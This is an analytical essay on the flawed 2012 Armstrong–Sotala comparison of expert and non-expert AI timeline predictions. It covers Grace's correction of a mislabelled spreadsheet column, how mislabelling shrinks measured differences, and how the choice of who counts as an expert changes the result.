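# Why expert and non-expert AI timeline predictions looked statistically alike

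## What was claimed in 2012, and on what data

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding relied on a spreadsheet column that they took to identify experts but that actually recorded the basis of each prediction, regardless of who made it. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction, and Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, attributed the mistake to a miscommunication about what his coding of the data meant. Every figure the paper gives for "experts" or "non-experts" therefore describes a mix of both.

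A timeline prediction gives a date, or a range of dates, for the arrival of human-level AI. Such predictions are about as old as the computer. In 1950, Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass his test of human-like conversation 30% of the time. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), wanted to know whether any class of predictor was more reliable than the rest. They understood human-level AI as a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of Beyond AI, a conference in Pilsen in November 2012. Armstrong also presented the results that year at the Singularity Summit, in a talk with the same main title, *How We’re Predicting AI* (2012).

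### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected the data in a literature search commissioned by the Singularity Institute. They found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Armstrong and Sotala's scheme for classifying predictions also includes conditional scenarios, plans to build an AI, and philosophical arguments that nobody could build one. The comparison of experts with non-experts uses only the 95 predictions that gave a timeline.

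The 95 predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, which he called the median estimate. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year. For a survey of several experts, he took the median expert's answer. If the predictor had dated something somewhat less or more advanced than human-level AI, and gave no other date, Armstrong used that date unchanged, reasoning that the list included about as many predictions of subhuman machines as of superhuman ones.

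These rules leave much to judgement. "Within thirty years" puts AI fifteen years away if read as a range and thirty if read as an end date, and Armstrong went back to extracts of the papers to decide such cases. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-edited version from Grace's research group, gives a starker example. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably do not mean to differ by half a century, but Armstrong's rules could place their predictions that far apart. The survey rule also hides any disagreement among respondents, since it turns many people's answers into one entry with the same weight as a single journalist's remark.

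None of this necessarily favours one group, since the same person applied the same rules to everybody. But it does add noise, which tends to blur any difference between the groups when it affects both alike. Armstrong acknowledged that the procedure was imprecise. He released the data with and without his own dates, and urged readers to work out their own before looking at his. When asked at the Summit whether he had filtered predictions by what the predictor meant by AI, he said he had kept anything close, because there was too little data to divide further.

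According to AI Impacts, the resulting dates for all 95 predictions have a median of 2030 and a mean of 2040. A few very distant dates pull the mean upwards. One of them is from Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by in 2012. He counted himself among the non-experts.

### The comparison as published

In the paper, an "expert" was someone with expertise in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, and a "non-expert" was a journalist, a writer or an amateur. These definitions gave 62 expert and 33 non-expert predictions.

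The comparison grew out of a test of two folk beliefs about AI forecasting. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, and only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. The second belief is that people always predict AI is fifteen to twenty-five years away, which is soon enough to make it worth working on but too distant for anyone to hold them to the prediction. To test this, Armstrong and Sotala computed the "time to AI", the number of years from when a prediction was made to the date it gave for AI. Turing's 1950 statement, read as a prediction for 2000, has a time to AI of fifty years.

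They then drew a histogram of time to AI for each group. Two years later Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, added a measure of spread, meaning how far predictions lie from one another. They used the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a prediction from the average of its group. These are the figures from the two papers, with the percentages and the non-expert count beyond 2100 worked out from them where the authors did not print them:

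| | "Experts" | "Non-experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline predictions | 62 | 33 |
| Time to AI of 16 to 25 years | 21 (34%) | 13 (39%) |
| Date beyond 2100 | 3 (5%) | 4 (12%) |
| Standard deviation, leaving out dates beyond 2100 | 26 years | 27 years |

Armstrong and Sotala regarded the cluster among experts as only weak evidence that experts favour that period. They found the non-experts' graph more damning because it looked "almost identical". They judged this by eye, without a statistical test. The shares are close in the one band for which they gave numbers. If two of the thirteen non-experts in that band had named a date outside it, the non-expert share would have been 33%, almost the same as the experts'.

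Armstrong and Sotala also compared these histograms with one for the fifteen predictions that had already failed, meaning their dates had passed without human-level AI. Most of the fifteen dated from before the "AI winter" of the eighties and nineties, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. Their histogram looked like the other two, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent predictors were probably repeating the errors of earlier ones. That suspicion is reasonable, but the fifteen are a selected set. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if it named a date before then, so a 1995 forecast of AI in fifty years could not have been included, even if it turns out to be wrong.

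### Similar dates, agreement and accuracy

Readers can easily draw three different conclusions from these numbers: that experts and non-experts name similar dates, that experts agree among themselves no more closely than non-experts do, and that experts are no more accurate. Even with correct labels, the published figures would not support all three equally well.

The evidence that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates is the pair of histograms and the shares of 34% and 39%. Those shares cover only about a third of each group. The only evidence about the remaining predictions is the general look of the graphs, and neither paper reports an average date for either group. AI Impacts remarks that whether a difference is "visible" in such data is a matter of judgement. The standard deviations do not show that the dates were similar, although the 2014 paper presents them as its evidence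 that expert predictions do not differ from the rest. Two groups whose dates centre on 2020 and 2050 can both have a standard deviation of 26 years.

The standard deviations measure how closely the predictions within each group agree, and at 26 and 27 years they look nearly equal. But they leave out dates beyond 2100, which removes one expert prediction in twenty and one non-expert prediction in eight. This probably reduces the non-experts' spread more, though how much depends on how far off those seven dates were. The figures also appear to describe the dates that people named over a period of six decades. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960 and someone who said it in 2010 predicted the same time to AI, but their dates are fifty years apart. Some of the 26 years must therefore come from the period the dataset covers. This also affects the 2012 paper's remark that gaps of fifty years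 between expert predictions are common, since such gaps would be more serious among people writing in the same year than among people writing two generations apart.

Spread does have a bearing on accuracy, but a limited one. Write *T* for the year in which human-level AI arrives and *m* for the average date that a group names. The mean squared error of the group's predictions is then

(standard deviation)² + (*m* − *T*)²

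A group's root-mean-square error (the square root of that sum) can never be smaller than the standard deviation of its dates. If the standard deviation is 26 years, the error is at least 26 years, whenever AI comes. This is the sound part of Armstrong and Sotala's argument that experts who contradict one another so widely cannot, as a body, be predicting well. However, it applies equally to non-experts, and it cannot show which group predicts better, because that also depends on the second term. Calculating that term requires each group's average date, which the papers do not give, and the year in which AI arrives, which nobody knew in 2012.

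The fifteen failed predictions come closest to a direct check on accuracy. They show that people have often predicted AI too early. Armstrong and Sotala treated the fifteen as one group. Comparing experts with non-experts would require knowing how many of each had made a prediction that could have failed by 2012, and how many of those predictions failed.

The paper acknowledges that the similarity of the two graphs "does not preclude the possibility of experts being more accurate", and takes it only as a strong hint that both groups reach their estimates through similar psychological processes. The caveat is right because the graphs show the predicted number of years until AI, not the predicted date. Two groups that named the same dates would be equally accurate, but two groups that gave the same waiting times in different decades might not be. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 1965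 was wrong, while one made in 2012 could not yet be judged.

The paper's conclusions go further than its caveat allows. Armstrong and Sotala write by the end of the introduction that "there seems to be no such thing as an 'AI expert' for timeline predictions", and in the closing section they find no indication that experts add any value in estimating dates. In the talk, Armstrong allowed that similar graphs do not prove that experts lack deep insight, but then said that there was no evidence of any predictive advantage and that a listener's guess was probably as good as an expert's. It is fair to say that the data showed no evidence of an advantage, though they could hardly have revealed one, but the database does not support the claim that a listener's guess is probably as accurate. Armstrong and Sotala also had grounds for doubting experts that do not depend on the labels, drawn from psychological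 research on the kinds of task at which expert judgement fails. Sotala made that point when he acknowledged the error, and added that the error does not affect the evidence from the wide disagreement among experts and the record of failed predictions either. These are reasons not to trust experts' dates very far, but they do not show whether non-experts' dates are any better or worse.

Armstrong's practical advice was milder than the slogan. He asked his audience to widen their uncertainty about when AI would arrive. When a listener asked whether that meant expecting AI later, he said it meant allowing for both earlier and later dates, and that his own 80% estimate was something like 5 to 100 years.

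The claim appeared in print twice more before anyone corrected it. The 2014 article repeated that there was no evidence of a difference, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that experts who choose to publish a date may not hold the typical views of their field. Springer reprinted the original paper the following year as *How we're predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015), and the abstract still describes expert predictions as "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions".

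Almost nine years after Grace's correction of May 2016, the AI company Google DeepMind set out its safety plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites the reprint, but not the correction, for the statement that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable. It uses the statement to support a remark that AI forecasters have a poor track record, and so treats a result about the similarity of two sets of dates as evidence about accuracy. A more recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites the same reprint only for the tendency to predict AI fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, and warns that the dataset behind it is limited. Over a third of all 95 predictions fall in that range, and this finding is safer to cite because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

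## Checking who was counted as an expert

The comparison of experts with non-experts depends on how each predictor was classified, yet the spreadsheet that Armstrong and Sotala released has no column for expertise. Grace called this the main clue that something had gone wrong. When a reader of her correction asked how she had found the error, she said she did not remember well. She guessed that she had wanted to see the comparison without the entries AI Impacts had removed, so she had searched the spreadsheet for the division into experts and non-experts and found none.

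### A column about methods

What the spreadsheet does record, under eight labels, is how each predictor arrived at a prediction:

- **Causal model:** the predictor reasons from known causes to an outcome, as physicists do.
- **Noncausal model:** the predictor extends a trend without explaining it. The usual example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.
- **Outside view:** the predictor groups AI with similar cases and assumes that it will follow the same pattern.
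- **Philosophical argument:** the predictor argues from general principles, often that AI is impossible.
- **Expert authority:** the prediction rests on an expert's judgement.
- **Non-expert authority:** the prediction rests on the judgement of a non-expert, or of an expert speaking outside their own field.
- **Restatement:** apparently, the entry repeats an earlier prediction.
- **Unclear.**

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also present the first six in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, as a scheme of prediction methods that their databases use. They explain that many predictions rely on the predictor's status, because an expert may have insights that the stated arguments do not fully capture. From the comments and context in the spreadsheet, Grace concluded that "expert authority" means either that an expert consulted their own intuition and gave no further justification, or that a non-expert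 relied on what experts thought.

The 2014 article is a good guide to how the scheme was supposed to work. In it, Armstrong and colleagues renamed the "expert authority" label "expert judgement" and applied the scheme to five famous predictions. They classed the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, under both expert judgement and the outside view. They classed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research under outside view, non-expert judgement and philosophical argument. Each label describes what a prediction rests on, and one prediction can rest on several things. An expert's prediction may therefore not fit the "expert authority" label if the expert argues from a model.

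Grace gave three reasons for thinking that Armstrong and Sotala had used this column to pick out experts. No other column could plausibly have served. "Expert authority" marks exactly 62 of the 95 entries and leaves 33, which matches the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. And Sotala himself suggested that they must have used it. A separate list of people with relevant expertise might well have come to about 62, but exactly 62 would be quite a coincidence.

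The division of labour helps explain how the mistake could happen. In *AI timeline prediction data* (2012), Armstrong credits Sotala with categorising the predictions, to which Armstrong added the dates. Armstrong had published the comparison five days earlier in a post on the forum LessWrong, *AI timeline predictions* (2012). There he described the 62 as having some expertise in fields relevant to AI and the other 33 as amateurs, "journalists, writers and such". So the misreading predates the conference in Pilsen by about three months.

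The conference paper's definitions are sensible and nearly the same. But it seems that nobody applied them to the 95 entries. The definitions describe what Armstrong took the column to mean.

### What each side contained

Both sides of the published comparison therefore mix experts with non-experts:

| Who made the prediction | "Expert authority" (62 entries, read as experts) | Any other label (33 entries, read as non-experts) |
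|---|---|---|
| An expert | Gave a date on intuition, without further reasons | Gave a model or an argument |
| A non-expert | Relied on what experts thought | Relied on anything else |

The 33 also include restatements and unclear entries where nobody's expert intuition was known to be involved.

The top right cell is the most awkward for the paper. Armstrong and Sotala advised readers to look for experts who present their findings as a model, because simple models often predict better than the experts who design them. If the column is read as a list of people, it places those experts among the journalists and amateurs. If experts with models had better judgement about dates, the comparison would have credited part of their advantage to the non-experts.

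Non-experts listed as experts cause a different problem. Under the paper's own definitions, a journalist who asks several AI researchers for a date and prints the answer is a non-expert, though there is some case for counting the prediction as an expert one because it came from the researchers.

### Names on the wrong side

Grace found five people in the dataset with entries on both sides of the comparison: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the statistician I. J. Good, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Each has at least one entry that relies on "expert authority" and at least one that does not. The entries were classified differently because these people gave reasons on one occasion and not on another, or because the person coding the entries thought so, not because their expertise had changed.

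The paper inferred from its graphs that the predictions came from similar psychological processes. For these five, that would be because the same person made both predictions. But Grace said their entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, and she did not think they were the main reason for the similarity.

She named five more people who seemed to be in the wrong group if "expert" means someone who works or has worked in AI. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on general intelligence, and Kevin Warwick, who works on cybernetics and robotics, were classified as non-experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were classified as experts.

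The paper's own, broader definition gives the same result in most of these cases. Goertzel, Hutter and Warwick have expertise in relevant fields on any reading, and Darrach is the kind of predictor the paper calls a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala cite his 1970 article in their introduction as an example of the claim that AI is just around the corner. Bostrom's case is more arguable, since the list of relevant fields is open-ended and he has written about AI for decades. But he founded the institute where Armstrong worked, and Armstrong counted his own 2007 prediction as a non-expert's. It is hard to think of a definition of AI expertise meant to separate the two.

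### How much ten wrong labels matter

Grace saw only about ten obviously dubious labels among the 95. She had not checked the data carefully or assessed everyone's expertise, so the number may well be higher. Another thirty entries seemed dubious to her for other reasons. These were probably mostly the same entries that AI Impacts had deleted from its version of the dataset, such as duplicates, survey summaries and statements that were not about general AI.

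A defender of the 2012 finding could reply that if some 85 labels out of 95 are right, the comparison cannot be far wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how far this reply holds. Write *E* for the average time to AI among real experts and *N* for the average among real non-experts. Let *p* be the share of entries labelled "expert" that really come from experts, and *q* the share of entries labelled "non-expert" that really come from non-experts. If the misplaced entries are typical of the group to which they belong, the averages of the two labelled groups are

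labelled experts: *pE* + (1 − *p*)*N*

labelled non-experts: *qN* + (1 − *q*)*E*

Subtracting one from the other gives

observed gap = (*p* + *q* − 1) × true gap

With perfect labels, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the whole gap is visible. If the labels are unrelated to expertise, *p* and *q* add up to 1 and the gap disappears, however large it really is. Between these extremes, wrong labels always make the groups look more alike than they are. As an illustration, if *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.6, and a true gap of 15 years appears as 9 years.

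Those values would mean about sixteen wrong labels, six among the 62 expert entries and ten among the 33 non-expert entries. Grace's examples allow a rougher but less arbitrary estimate. Suppose that all five people who appear on both sides are experts, and that each has one entry on the non-expert side. With Goertzel, Hutter and Warwick, that side has eight misplaced entries. Bostrom and Darrach account for two more on the expert side, bringing the total to ten. This matches Grace's count, though she did not say she reached it this way. Then *p* is 60/62, or 0.97, and *q* is 25/33, or 0.76. The multiplier is 0.73, so a true gap of 15 years would appear as 11.

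The result depends somewhat on where the ten errors are. If all of them were among the 62, the multiplier would be 0.84, and if all were among the 33, it would be 0.70. An error in the smaller group reduces the measured difference nearly twice as much, because each entry is a larger share of that group. So mislabeling about a tenth of the entries hides between a sixth and nearly a third of any real difference.

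The defender is therefore partly right. Ten wrong labels would not make a large gap vanish. If Armstrong and Sotala had calculated the two averages and found them equal, correcting the labels in this way would give no reason to expect a large gap, because zero divided by 0.73 is zero. But they only compared histograms by eye, which makes a gap of 9 or 11 years easier to miss than one of 15. With so few predictions, even a 15-year gap might go unnoticed.

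Wrong labels also make the two groups' spreads look more alike. Suppose the true standard deviations were 20 years for experts and 30 for non-experts, and their averages were 15 years apart. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, the labelled groups would show standard deviations of about 22 and 28. The 2014 article reports 26 and 27, and at the same error rates those figures imply true spreads only about two years apart. So wrong labels probably do not mask a large difference in spread between experts and non-experts, unless far more labels are wrong than Grace noticed. This counts in favour of Armstrong and Sotala, although the figures have the other weaknesses already described.

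The formula also assumes that misplaced entries are typical of their true group, which is not quite right. If a journalist has passed on an expert's date, the prediction resembles an expert's, and placing it among the experts blurs the averages less than the formula implies. The formula also ignores people who appear in both groups, such as Kurzweil, whose opinions make the two samples more alike than samples of different people would be. For these reasons I wouldn't put much weight on the exact multiplier, but only a rather odd pattern of labelling errors would have no effect at all.

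### What the comparison did measure

Armstrong and Sotala did find that predictions resting on expert authority look much like predictions resting on something else, though this was not the result they intended. Grace thought this sounded interesting but was probably unsurprising, because it seems fairly random whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion. For example, Kurzweil sometimes extrapolates from computer hardware growth and sometimes does not, but his predicted date hardly changes.

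Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that predictions based on models are superior to those based on judgement. If experts generally name the same date with a model as without one, however, they may be choosing models that fit a date they already believe. Comparing the 62 with the 33 can't settle this, because each group also contains non-experts. A proper test would compare experts who gave reasons with experts who did not.

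### The correction and its reach

In November 2012, within days of the paper's announcement, a commenter on *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, the LessWrong post that introduced it, called the comparison a little misleading and remembered many non-experts basing their predictions on what experts had been saying. Another commenter replied that they did not remember this, but that the first had probably seen more of the data. Neither asked how the experts had been identified.

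Three months later, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), a short post written on Sotala's behalf, made a stronger claim. It described the earlier result as little difference in "predictive accuracy" and left out the paper's caveat on that point.

The first public doubt about the analysis itself seems to have come from Grace's own group. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) listed the similarity of expert and lay opinions among the reasons people give for distrusting AI timelines, but noted that errors in the analysis put this finding in doubt. It did not describe the errors, which Grace explained eleven months later. She had hoped to classify the predictors properly and repeat the comparison first, but published without doing so to stop people from relying on the result in the meantime.

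Sotala credited the discovery of the error to the open data. On his publications page, *Academic Papers*, he warns under the 2012 paper that one of its conclusions is flawed and refers readers to Grace's post. The page also lists the 2014 article, which makes the same comparison, but without a warning.

MIRI's edition of the 2012 paper, the authors' version of the 2014 article and Springer's abstract all still present the finding without a correction. In July 2026 the online library of the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian research organisation, was still displaying the original abstract under *How we're predicting AI—or failing to*. Google DeepMind's 2025 citation of the reprint is the most prominent sign that the paper is still spreading the error. Grace's correction is on AI Impacts' website and Sotala's is on his own, so someone who finds the paper through its publisher or a library would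 see neither.

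## Sorting the same predictions by profession

Grace corrected Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 finding without reclassifying the predictors, but her group, AI Impacts, had already sorted many of the same predictions by profession for other purposes. It published its edition of the 2012 dataset in May 2015, a year before the correction. Grace reprinted a graph from that work in her correction as the best available substitute for a comparison of experts with non-experts, and she thought the groups looked fairly different. However, the same predictions can make experts and non-experts look alike, depending on who counts as an expert.

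### From 95 predictions to 65

AI Impacts removed the duplicates, survey summaries and statements about other kinds of AI, along with some entries that looked like the product of a biased search and predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes predictions that I. J. Good made in 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970. A dataset that included all four would partly measure how often Good wrote about the subject. AI Impacts then added some predictions the original search had missed. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 predictions to 65, though AI Impacts kept editing it and the number may have changed since.

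The deletions and additions left the median of Armstrong's dates at 2030. AI Impacts also introduced its own measure, the earliest year by which a person's statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist, and the median on that measure is 2037. This measure can make people look more pessimistic than they are. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, AI Impacts records 3000, even if the speaker expects it centuries sooner.

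AI Impacts quickly sorted the predictors into four groups: AGI researchers (those working specifically on general intelligence), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, called the procedure imprecise. It relied mostly on what her colleague Paul Christiano knew about the people and their fields, plus some Google searches. Christiano did not think he had looked at the predicted dates before sorting, though he probably knew some of them already.

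These are the medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The futurists have two medians because AI Impacts gives 2030 on its dataset page and 2031 in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the most interesting, since those groups are the largest. Their medians are 18 years apart, and about 85% of the AGI researchers predicted an earlier date than the median for other AI researchers. The gap grows from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty between the least optimistic.

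AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier. This could explain part of the 18-year gap but hardly all of it, because most of the predictions were made within about twelve years.

The median of 2101 for "others" is much less reliable. It comes from six predictions, and elsewhere on the same page AI Impacts uses 2062 as the median for this group. The late date may also partly reflect vagueness rather than pessimism, because the date measure would assign about 2100 to someone who says only that AI will arrive "this century".

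In this dataset, AI researchers predicted later dates than futurists only after 2000. Before then, the median prediction was 1988 for the seven AI researchers, 2031 for the eight futurists, and 2036 for the three others. None of the early predictors was an AGI researcher. AI Impacts thinks the AI researchers' dates were earlier at least partly because many of their predictions come from the first years of the field.

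### Armstrong's table

When Grace showed him the error, Armstrong replied with a new analysis of the four groups. He used time to AI, which removes the problem of people writing in different years, and he apparently included the predictions from before 2000. He gave the share of each group that predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, and the share that predicted it in more than 75:

| Group | 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years |
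|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% (7 of 13) | 8% (1 of 13) |
| Other AI researchers | 27% (6 of 22) | 23% (5 of 22) |
| Futurists | 47% (7 of 15) | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Others | 13% (1 of 8) | 50% (4 of 8) |
| All | 36% (21 of 58) | 22% (13 of 58) |

Armstrong printed only the percentages. The counts in brackets are inferred from them, as the smallest whole numbers that produce both of a group's percentages. They add up to the right figures for all groups together, which gives the inference some support. They are also close to the group sizes on the AI Impacts page, where the early and late predictions together number 13, 23, 14 and 9.

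Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but saw a few patterns. AGI researchers were optimistic and much like futurists, while the "others" group was pessimistic. He also thought every group except "others" still clearly favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. But among AI researchers outside AGI, six predictions fell in that range and five were for more than 75 years away, so "clearly" seems too strong.

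Grace admitted that the line between a futurist and someone who merely pronounces on the future was blurry, and suspected that Christiano might have been more inclined to call people futurists if they were confident about futuristic technology. If so, the sorting produced some of the difference between futurists and others. The groups are so small that moving one futurist with a date in the 10-to-25-year band into "others" would raise the share of dates in that band among "others" from 13% to 22%.

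### Moving the line

The 2012 paper compared two groups, while Armstrong's table has four. The obvious way to reduce these to two is to combine both kinds of researcher into one group and futurists and others into a second. The shares predicting AI in 10 to 25 years are then 13 of 35 (37%) for researchers and 8 of 23 (35%) for outsiders, so experts and non-experts again look alike.

The expert and non-expert figures are alike because each pools two groups whose predictions differ. Futurists have the earliest median date of all four groups and others have the latest, and pooling them gives a share near the middle. Among the researchers, 54% and 27% likewise combine to give 37%. The differences are visible when all four groups are shown separately, but an analyst who saw only the pooled figures might conclude, as Armstrong and Sotala did, that expertise makes no visible difference.

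The same 58 predictions give quite different answers if the line goes elsewhere:

| Who counts as an expert | 10 to 25 years: experts | 10 to 25 years: everyone else | Over 75 years: experts | Over 75 years: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers only | 54% | 31% | 8% | 27% |
| All AI researchers, including AGI | 37% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| AI researchers outside AGI only | 27% | 42% | 23% | 22% |
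| All researchers and futurists | 40% | 13% | 18% | 50% |

Experts name dates in the 10-to-25-year band far more often than everyone else if only AGI researchers count as experts, but less often if only the other AI researchers do. The groups are so small that some of these gaps could easily be due to chance, and the table is better evidence about how the definition of "expert" affects the comparison than about the people in it.

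This partly supports Armstrong and Sotala. Their intended definition is closest to the one that pools all the researchers, so with correct labels they might well have seen the same similarity in the middle of their graphs. The distant dates are less alike, at 17% and 30%, though these represent only six and seven predictions. Their definition also leaves it unclear whether futurists with technical expertise, such as Kurzweil and Moravec, count as experts. If they do, the comparison becomes more like the one in the last row of the table, where the difference is large.

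### Who should count as an expert

Defining experts by field is reasonable, because AI researchers generally know more than journalists about what current systems can do and why earlier approaches failed. But the field contains groups that disagree. Grace pointed out that "expert predictions" about AI usually come from some mix of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and that a different mix could move the median by around two decades.

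Publications offer a more objective test. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, complained that most surveys had polled enthusiasts, or people who mostly weren't AI scientists, or had no objective rule for choosing participants. One had gone to people whom the economist Robin Hanson happened to ask. The only survey he found without these problems had gone to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Grace's later surveys similarly chose participants by their publications. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about these surveys, Grace contrasts this approach with "less transparent judgments of expertise", a phrase that fairly describes how her group had sorted the 2012 dataset.

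A publication record shows that someone can do AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes this point in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts updated in 2026. A researcher who publishes on one type of algorithm can still be a poor judge of trends across the field.

One reason to prefer predictions from people who work on general AI is that they have to think about what a human-level machine would require, while someone who improves speech recognition may never need to. 80,000 Hours makes a related case for the leaders of AI companies, who know the most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. But these leaders also have an interest in promoting their work and raising money, and they probably wouldn't be running AI companies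 if they thought the goal was a century away.

The remaining option is to ignore profession and choose people who have forecast well, which none of the other definitions requires. Armstrong and Sotala listed a good track record among the few objective signs that an expert deserves trust. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of surveys on the future of AI, takes most of its superforecasters from the most accurate 2% of participants in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. But the tournament questions were mostly about near-term politics, and 80,000 Hours warns that skill at answering them may not carry over to predicting radically new events decades away.

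The definition of an expert still affects the comparison in more recent data. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, while the median of only five AI specialists was 46%. Sorting the 2012 dataset by forecasting record would be nearly impossible, since many of its predictions are decades older than the tournaments used to identify superforecasters.

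Publications are probably the best basis for defining experts in a comparison like the one in 2012, mainly because another researcher could repeat the sorting and get the same groups. Forecasting skill is a better basis if the aim is to decide whose predictions to believe. In either case, researchers have to choose the definition before they look at the predicted dates. With four defensible definitions and 58 predictions, an analyst who chose afterwards could report that experts are more optimistic than non-experts, less optimistic, or about the same.

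### Optimists who choose the field

Even a carefully defined profession is not a pure measure of knowledge, because people choose their professions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's view of AI timelines as depending partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. Both groups would then predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts.

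Suppose 100 equally well-informed computer scientists have guesses spread evenly from 10 to 60 years, with a median of 35. If the 20 most optimistic go into AGI research, their median is 15 years and the median of the other 80 is 40. The medians are now 25 years apart, even though the two groups are equally well informed. The AGI researchers' median is 20 years from the original and the other group's is only 5 years from it, which is why AI Impacts expects most of the bias to be in the smaller group. People choose careers for many other reasons, so the actual effect is presumably weaker.

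AI Impacts estimates that selection bias among AGI researchers is probably no larger than the gap between their predictions and those of other AI researchers, which is roughly two decades. That limit is reasonable if every other difference between the groups also makes AGI researchers predict earlier dates. But AI Impacts concedes that expertise could make predictions earlier or later. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, they would predict later dates, which would hide part of the selection bias. The bias could then be larger than the gap.

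Knowledge alone might also explain the gap. Grace suggested that human-level AI may be close, and that AGI researchers may see this before others do. Or they may be underestimating how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. She tried to separate the explanations by the shape of each group's predictions. Underestimating one's own project might shrink every waiting time by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers look like the optimistic end of the wider field, and knowledge might rule out certain dates or bring the predictions closer together. But all of these produce similar curves and roughly fit the data. If AGI researchers halved every waiting time, a wait of 10 years would fall by 5 and a wait of 120 by 60, much like the widening gap that AI Impacts found. Selection could also produce a widening gap.

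Grace found it hard to imagine that selection played no part, and that seems right, but it is less clear how much of the gap selection explains. Later evidence does not obviously favour either insight or bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted a single year's progress about as well as others did.

The dataset also leaves out people who have a view but never publish it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in different decades of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because the rest have no reason to. If this happens in every profession, it removes late dates from all the groups and tends to make them look more alike than they are. AI Impacts compared the public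 statements with surveys of roughly similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later.

Not everyone in the dataset volunteered a date, though. Muehlhauser found that 23 of the 65 predictions came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and another 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many through mailing lists. Kruel asked all his interviewees much the same questions, and they included a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist. Such people probably make up a good part of the "others". If so, the contrast between optimistic futurists and pessimistic others is partly between people who chose to announce a date and people who gave one because Kruel asked.

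## Could so few predictions have shown a difference?

Even if every label in the 2012 dataset had been right, the comparison could have missed a real difference between experts and non-experts, because it used only 95 predictions and the predicted dates varied by decades. A reader nearly made this point in August 2012, in the comments on Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions*.

Armstrong had noticed that the experts' graph rose slightly at 50 years while the amateurs' did not, and that the amateurs were relatively more likely to name a date over 75 years away. The commenter replied that both differences were well within the range of random fluctuation. People can spot such differences by eye, the commenter wrote, but they can't see how many similarly "different" pairs of graphs chance could have produced. The commenter was over 95% confident that a formal analysis would find no difference.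 Armstrong agreed, and said he had not run one because, with so little data and so many potential biases, it would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty". Armstrong and Sotala's paper doesn't include a test either, so its finding that the two groups were alike rests on comparing the graphs by eye.

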